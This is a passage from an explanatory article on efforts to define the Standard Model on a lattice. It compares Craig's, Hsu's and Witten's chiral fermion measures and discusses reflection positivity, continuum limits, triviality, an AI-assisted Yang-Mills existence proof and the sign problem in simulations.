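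The theorem concerns gauge fields chosen in advance, while the path integral also averages over fields that vary strongly from one lattice point to the next. Liu's result therefore does not prove that the two constructions describe the same physics, though it makes this plausible.

Liu discloses using language models, mostly GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1, to help develop proofs, check arguments and edit the text. Astra thus contributed to Craig's, Hsu's and Liu's papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three fully separate derivations would be. Witten's definition of the fermion integral rests mainly on theorems that mathematicians and physicists established well before 2026.

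### The three constructions compared

| | Craig | Hsu | Witten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields on the lattice | Gauge field and fermions | Gauge and Higgs fields | Gauge field |
| Source of the phase | Measure current from successive refinements | Transport from a reference field | Eta invariant in five dimensions |
| Locality | Measure current falls off exponentially | Interpolation is local; locality of the fermion weight in the links is unproved | Interpolated field in a hypercube depends only on that hypercube's links |
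| Gauge groups | All four Standard Model groups; SU(N) theories that pass two tests | Standard Model with q = 6 | Any compact group with anomaly-free fermions |
| Computation | Finite matrices, but an infinite series of refinements | Continuum spectrum for every link configuration | Possible in principle from continuum spectra |

Craig's clearest advantage is locality. In any correct theory, massless fermions make distant parts of the gauge field influence each other, so the full fermion integral cannot be local. The choice of measure should add no further long-range influence, and Craig proves an explicit bound on this for all admissible fields. The continuum versions are more general and have a much shorter derivation. In all three constructions, Z_F(U) is complex, so standard simulations, which treat the weight of a configuration as a probability, do not work.

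The papers also differ in how much they depend on Craig's proof. Hsu needs only the interpolation, while Liu uses some of Craig's estimates and the formula for the response of the measure. Witten gives a separate interpolation, so an error in Craig's long comparison of lattices would not affect Witten's regularization.

### A critical result about overlap fermions

The most critical response concerns the fermions rather than the measure. Lu and Shao (2026), in *On reflection positivity of lattice chiral fermions*, show that the overlap fermion of a single handedness, the basis of Lüscher's framework, is not reflection positive at finite lattice spacing in two or four dimensions. The standard method for turning a Euclidean lattice theory into a quantum theory therefore fails to give a space of states with a self-adjoint Hamiltonian, the operator that represents energy and generates time evolution.

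The overlap fermion with both handednesses is reflection positive, so the problem comes from keeping only one. Lu and Shao find a further obstacle in two dimensions, where the action of the one-handed fermion becomes nonlocal if the lattice has a boundary. They expected this, because the corresponding continuum fermion has a gravitational anomaly.

Craig uses the same overlap fermions, so this result is directly relevant to reflection positivity, which is not proved in the preprint. It doesn't contradict Craig's theorem, which doesn't cover that property.

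## What a working definition still requires: positivity, a continuum limit and computation

The failure that Lu and Shao found matters because a Euclidean path integral gives only averages over fields. Physicists construct quantum states, energies and probabilities from these averages, and the standard construction requires reflection positivity.

### From averages to probabilities

Choose one of the four lattice directions as time and place a mirror at time zero. Let F be any combination of the fields on the mirror and at positive times. Its reflection ΘF is the same combination at the mirrored points, with complex-conjugated coefficients. The theory is reflection positive if

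⟨(ΘF) F⟩ ≥ 0 for every F.

This average is then the squared length of the quantum state that F prepares at time zero. Probabilities in quantum theory are ratios of squared lengths, so the inequality rules out negative probabilities. Shifting F by one time step defines an operator on these states, the transfer matrix T. If T has only positive eigenvalues, each equals e^(−aE), where a is the lattice spacing and E is the energy of a state.

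A violation can be hard to see. Let C(t) be the average of a real quantity O at one time multiplied by O at a time t steps later. For F = O(1) − αO(0), with a real number α, the condition becomes

C(2) − 2αC(1) + α²C(0) ≥ 0.

The function C(t) = (1/2)^t + (1/4)^t satisfies C(2) − 2αC(1) + α²C(0) ≥ 0 for every real α. The function C(t) = 2(1/2)^t − (1/4)^t is also positive at all times t ≥ 0, but it fails this condition. Its values at t = 0, 1 and 2 are 1, 0.75 and 0.4375, so the left-hand side equals −0.125 when α = 0.75. Its second term has a negative coefficient and belongs to a ghost, a state with negative probability.

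### What crosses the mirror

For force fields alone, the proof is short if the mirror passes through lattice points. Every plaquette then lies on one side of the mirror or in it, so the weight splits into a factor from the right and its mirror image from the left. With the links on the mirror held fixed, the two sides contribute the absolute square of a number, which cannot be negative.

Craig's fermions do not split in this way, because the overlap operator connects every lattice point to every other, including points on opposite sides of the mirror. The chiral projector and the phase of the measure also depend on links on both sides. All these connections decay exponentially with distance, but even a very small term can violate an exact inequality.

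Long-range couplings alone do not rule out reflection positivity, since the overlap fermion with both handednesses has them and is still reflection positive. If Craig's full theory is reflection positive at finite spacing, averaging over the links must restore the positivity that the one-handed fermions lack.

The admissibility bound causes a separate difficulty, which appears when the mirror lies halfway between two time steps. Positivity there requires T to have no negative eigenvalues. In a theory with a single charge, suppose the weight is 1 when a plaquette's angle is below δ and 0 otherwise. For a single link angle θ, T multiplies the wave e^(inθ) by

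sin(nδ)/(πn).

For δ = 1/60, this is negative for every n from 189 to 376. A weight that falls linearly to zero at δ avoids the problem in this example, because its factors are proportional to (1 − cos nδ)/n², which is never negative. But Craig cites a 2004 paper in which Michael Creutz argued that the usual admissibility condition is incompatible with a positive transfer matrix. Craig lists reconciling the two as a task for later work.

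The best positive result so far is Hsu's proof of reflection positivity for a different construction, which uses continuum fermions and a modified interpolation of the links. The proof assumes a mirror through lattice points, no Yukawa interactions and θ = 0. It allows a bound on the plaquettes as long as the weight is the same for both directions around them. Hsu did not prove that the modified interpolation has the same continuum limit as Craig's. The case with Yukawa interactions, which the Standard Model needs, also remains open.

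According to Newsroom America, Craig said in November that he was thinking about this question a lot. His theory could still work if positivity fails at finite spacing. Simulations of the strong force often use actions that lack exact positivity, and physicists expect the violations to disappear on fine lattices. Craig's theory would then need a proof that its own violations disappear too.

### The measure current in smooth fields

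Craig has a first result about the measure current on fine lattices. It concerns links calculated from a smooth SU(5) field on a torus of fixed physical size, as the lattice spacing a shrinks.

When the color axes are carried outward from the midpoint of a link, the logarithm of each nearby link matrix is of order a² times the field strength. The color-trace identity removes all terms with fewer than four of these logarithms, so the current could start at order (a²)⁴ = a⁸.

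Symmetry also removes this term. Each reflection reverses three of the current's four components, so reversing all four coordinates reverses every component. A product of four field strengths does not change sign under this reversal, so it cannot appear in the current. The remaining current is at most of order a⁹, which becomes a⁶ after dividing by a³ to convert to physical units.

The effect on the fermion integral is equally small. A smooth change of the field alters each link by an amount of order a, and the torus has about a⁻⁴ links, so the measure term is of order

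a⁻⁴ · a · a⁹ = a⁶.

Halving the spacing therefore divides the bound by 64. For smooth fields, the choice of phase has no effect in the continuum limit, as Lüscher's earlier analysis suggested.

### Why this is not the continuum limit

The estimate holds the field fixed as the lattice becomes finer. In the path integral, however, the typical field changes with the lattice, because the links fluctuate at every scale down to the spacing a. A typical plaquette differs from the identity by order g, the coupling at the scale of the spacing, rather than by order a².

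For the strong force with six quarks, the leading formula is

g² ≈ 8π²/[7 ln(ℓ/a)],

where ℓ is roughly the size of a proton. Reducing a from ℓ/10 to ℓ/1,000 divides a² by 10,000 but g² only by 3. In such rough fields the measure current has no obvious factor of a⁶. Its effects may still amount to local terms that disappear in the limit or only adjust the couplings, as Lüscher showed in perturbation theory, but Craig's estimate does not establish this.

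To obtain a continuum limit of the interacting theory, one has to control the current and also adjust the couplings in the action as the lattice spacing a shrinks, so that measurable quantities such as particle masses stay fixed. One must then prove that the averages ⟨O⟩ converge, and that their limit is reflection positive, has the full rotational symmetry of spacetime and describes particles that interact. Craig and Hsu both leave this problem open.

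### What the Yang-Mills proof contributes

In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang-Mills theory exists in four dimensions. Yang-Mills theories describe force fields of the kind found in the Standard Model. *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) explains that physicists had long calculated with them successfully, but nobody had proved that the theory itself, without approximations, satisfies a consistent set of axioms.

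Newsroom America reports that Craig regards this proof as the missing piece of the puzzle. The hope is reasonable, because Craig's theorem lacks a theory in continuous spacetime that includes the rough fields, and the proof supplies one for the force field.

A committee of five experts checked OpenAI's submission. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reported on 25 November that OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to identify the theory as Yang-Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. Craig's Lean proof still needs this kind of human scrutiny.

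The theorem the committee checked concerns "pure Yang-Mills theory", as Douglas and colleagues had specified on 3 November. This theory has no fermions and no Higgs field. Including hypercharge would add nothing interesting, because a force field with a single charge does not interact with itself. Without charged matter, the hypercharge field is described by a free theory, whose existence was never in doubt.

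Without fermions, the weight of a force field is positive, so one can treat it as a probability and use that to bound averages. Integrating over Craig's fermions multiplies this weight by a complex number, so contributions with different phases can cancel in the normalization Z. A proof for the Standard Model would have to control these cancellations as the lattice becomes finer.

The Higgs field adds its own difficulties. *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) treats force and Higgs fields together, but only in two dimensions, where fields fluctuate much less at short distances than in four.

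Existence is also only half of the Millennium Prize problem that Jaffe and Witten formulated in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*. The other half is to prove that the theory has a mass gap, meaning that its lightest particle has a positive mass. Antipov (2026) noted in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами* on 1 December that the million-dollar problem was still unsolved. The lack of a mass gap proof does not prevent a definition of the Standard Model, which has no overall gap because it contains the massless photon. But it does limit what mathematicians can yet prove about the particles of a theory they know to exist.

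OpenAI's announcement went beyond pure Yang-Mills theory. KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group* mentions the theory of the strong force and "completions of the Standard Model". DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) describes the last step as a grand unified theory that covers the Standard Model at very short distances. The committee released this material on 25 November, marked as unassessed. The material may be more relevant to Craig's hope than pure Yang-Mills theory is, since it includes matter.

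### Triviality

A completion may be necessary because the Standard Model by itself may have no interacting continuum limit. The hypercharge coupling g′ grows at short distances. With α = g′²/4π and all known particles included, the leading formula is

1/α(ℓ) = 1/α(a) + 1.09 ln(ℓ/a).

Here α(a) is the coupling at the lattice spacing a, and α(ℓ) is the coupling at a longer distance ℓ. Since 1/α(a) cannot be negative, α(ℓ) is at most 1/[1.09 ln(ℓ/a)], which goes to zero as a does. In that limit, charged matter completely screens the force at longer distances, however strong it is on the lattice. Physicists call a theory trivial if its interactions vanish in this way.

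The measured value of 1/α is about 98 at a distance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸ meters. The formula is consistent with this value only for lattice spacings above about 10⁻⁵⁷ meters, because α(a) becomes infinite at that spacing. This argument is not a proof, because the formula assumes a small coupling and so fails before α(a) becomes infinite.

Michael Aizenman and Hugo Duminil-Copin proved that a single scalar field with a quartic self-interaction, the simplest relative of the Higgs field, becomes a free field in the continuum limit of the standard four-dimensional lattice models. Their theorem does not cover a Higgs doublet that interacts with force fields and quarks. With those interactions and the measured masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark, perturbation theory predicts that the Higgs self-coupling at first decreases at higher energies. Hypercharge is therefore a clearer obstacle for the real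 Standard Model than the Higgs self-coupling.

### A conflict with the admissibility bound

The smallest allowed spacing also weakens the usual defense of Craig's restriction to admissible fields, which is that typical plaquettes satisfy it on a fine enough lattice. With the bounds in the proof, this would require a spacing far smaller than the one at which the hypercharge formula breaks down.

The proof that the spectral gap exists requires plaquettes within 1/60 of the identity. The interpolation requires them to be within a smaller distance ε, below about 1/5,000. This is because, in Craig's estimate, the results of carrying color directly between two points and carrying it through a third can differ by 630ε or more, and the construction needs a total inconsistency below 1/8.

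Even the looser value of 1/60 is unattainable in practice. According to the leading formula, the strong coupling falls to 1/60 only when the lattice spacing is about 10^(−17,600) times the size of a proton. At a spacing of 10⁻⁵⁷ meters, the coupling is still about 0.34, twenty times too large.

The hypercharge field also violates the bound. One of the entries in the SU(5) matrix is z³, and with the simplest action its phase around a plaquette typically fluctuates by about 0.35 g′. For the measured g′ of about 0.36, this is 0.13, and the fluctuations are larger on finer lattices. Excluding all fields outside the bound would suppress these fluctuations, which amounts to weakening the force. Since the hypercharge coupling only decreases at longer distances, the theory could not recover the measured value.

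The theorem holds for any coupling, so none of this affects it. But a realistic version needs either a much larger ε or an action that suppresses short waves, so that the field is smooth on the scale of the lattice. There is room to improve the proven bounds, because overlap fermions in simulations remain local in fields that violate these bounds by a wide margin.

### What "definition" can mean

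If the Standard Model is trivial, no theory in continuous spacetime has exactly its particles and its measured couplings. A definition must then be a family of lattice theories, each with a small but nonzero spacing and with couplings adjusted to match measured values. These theories must all give the same predictions at distances much longer than their spacings.

Such a definition could be extremely accurate. Lattice effects typically shrink as a power of the ratio of the lattice spacing to the distance of interest. Suppose they shrink as the square of this ratio, and the spacing is 10⁻³⁵ meters, close to the Planck length, where physicists expect quantum gravity to matter. The lattice would then change predictions at 10⁻¹⁸ meters by about one part in 10³⁴. The limit of 10⁻⁵⁷ meters is far below the Planck length, so triviality would have no practical consequences.

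Exact properties at finite spacing matter more with this kind of definition. A method that restores gauge invariance only in the continuum limit would never restore it completely, whereas Craig's measure is gauge invariant on every lattice. For the same reason, a failure of reflection positivity would never disappear completely, so physicists would have to show that its effects stay confined to distances near the lattice spacing.

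Another option is to complete the Standard Model with a larger theory. In a grand unified theory, hypercharge is part of a larger nonabelian group, whose coupling can shrink at short distances. The continuum limit may then exist, but it would be the limit of a theory with additional particles, which reduces to the Standard Model only approximately, at long distances.

### The cost of one phase

Calculating anything with the measure is a separate problem. Craig wrote in the preprint that the formulation is "one of principle, rather than practice", and repeated the point in the November post.

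A few terms of the infinite sum over refinements might be enough, because the bounds on the terms shrink by a factor of 81 each time. The matrix calculations are a bigger problem. Standard methods for a full matrix take time proportional to the cube of its number of rows, and each refinement multiplies that number by 81, so the time grows by a factor of 81³ = 531,441. A single phase also requires many such calculations, because the current has to be added up along a path from the reference field to the field of interest. Locality permits faster methods, but they still have to handle the finer lattices.

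In an appendix, Craig replaces the comparisons with polynomials in the original links. Their coefficients are fixed numbers, so one could calculate them once and use them for every field. To obtain a polynomial, Craig averages each local part of the current over nearby link matrices with the weight

[(1 + Re tr(g)/5)/2]^m,

where g is the matrix that separates the two values of a link. The weight is itself a polynomial in the link matrices and their adjoints, and it becomes concentrated near g = 1 as m grows.

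For a single angle, the corresponding weight is [(1 + cos θ)/2]^m. Averaging cos θ with this weight multiplies it by m/(m + 1), which is 1/2, 4/5, 16/17 and 64/65 for m = 1, 4, 16 and 64. Adding the differences between successive averages to the first average gives a series that converges to cos θ. Craig does the same for the current and obtains an exact series.

The guaranteed error for a general function shrinks only as 1/√m, so halving it means quadrupling m. Apart from an unknown constant, an error below 1 percent requires m = 16,384, the first power of four above 10,000. The degree of the polynomial can be as large as m times the number of links involved, plus two. With this m and a hundred links, the degree can exceed 1.6 million.

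When the series is cut off, the current still rotates correctly with the color axes, but its divergence and its phases around loops are only approximately right. The measure then depends slightly on the path from the reference field. On the lattice with 960,000 current components, an error of 10⁻⁸ in each can add up to 0.01 radians per unit of path length. Craig proves that fermion amplitudes on a fixed lattice converge to the exact ones as the approximation improves, but leaves open how much computation this takes.

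### The sign problem

Even with a fast way to calculate the measure, the usual simulation method would fail. A path integral with hundreds of thousands of variables is too large to evaluate point by point, so for the strong force, a computer generates random link configurations, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and averages the measured quantity over this sample.

These calculations already require a lot of computing power. According to IAIFI, a research institute for AI and fundamental physics, one configuration in a full-scale calculation contains about 10¹¹ numbers. IAIFI also explains that on finer lattices the standard algorithm gets stuck in one part of the space of configurations and needs far more steps to explore the rest. With Craig's admissibility bound, a simulation that changes the links gradually can never reach a region with a different instanton number, so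 the relative weights of the regions have to come from another method, in addition to their free constant phases.

In a chiral theory the weight e^(−S)Z_F is complex and cannot serve as a probability. One can sample with its absolute value and include the phase e^(iα) in the measured quantity:

⟨O⟩ = ⟨O e^(iα)⟩₀ / ⟨e^(iα)⟩₀,

where the subscript marks averages over this sample. The formula is exact, but the denominator usually shrinks exponentially with the number of lattice points. Suppose it is 0.1 on a small lattice. Random errors decrease as one over the square root of the sample size, so about 100 independent configurations are needed to distinguish it from zero. Doubling each side of the lattice multiplies the number of points by 16, the average phase falls to 0.1¹⁶ = 10⁻¹⁶, and the required number rises to 10³². This is called the sign problem, and the continuum constructions share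 it.

The color-trace identity may make the sign problem milder for the Standard Model than for a general complex weight. Terms with up to four generators don't contribute to the phase, and the strong force alone produces no phase. The weak and hypercharge couplings are fairly small, so the phase per lattice point could also be small. That would make larger lattices manageable, but the cancellations would still grow exponentially with volume.
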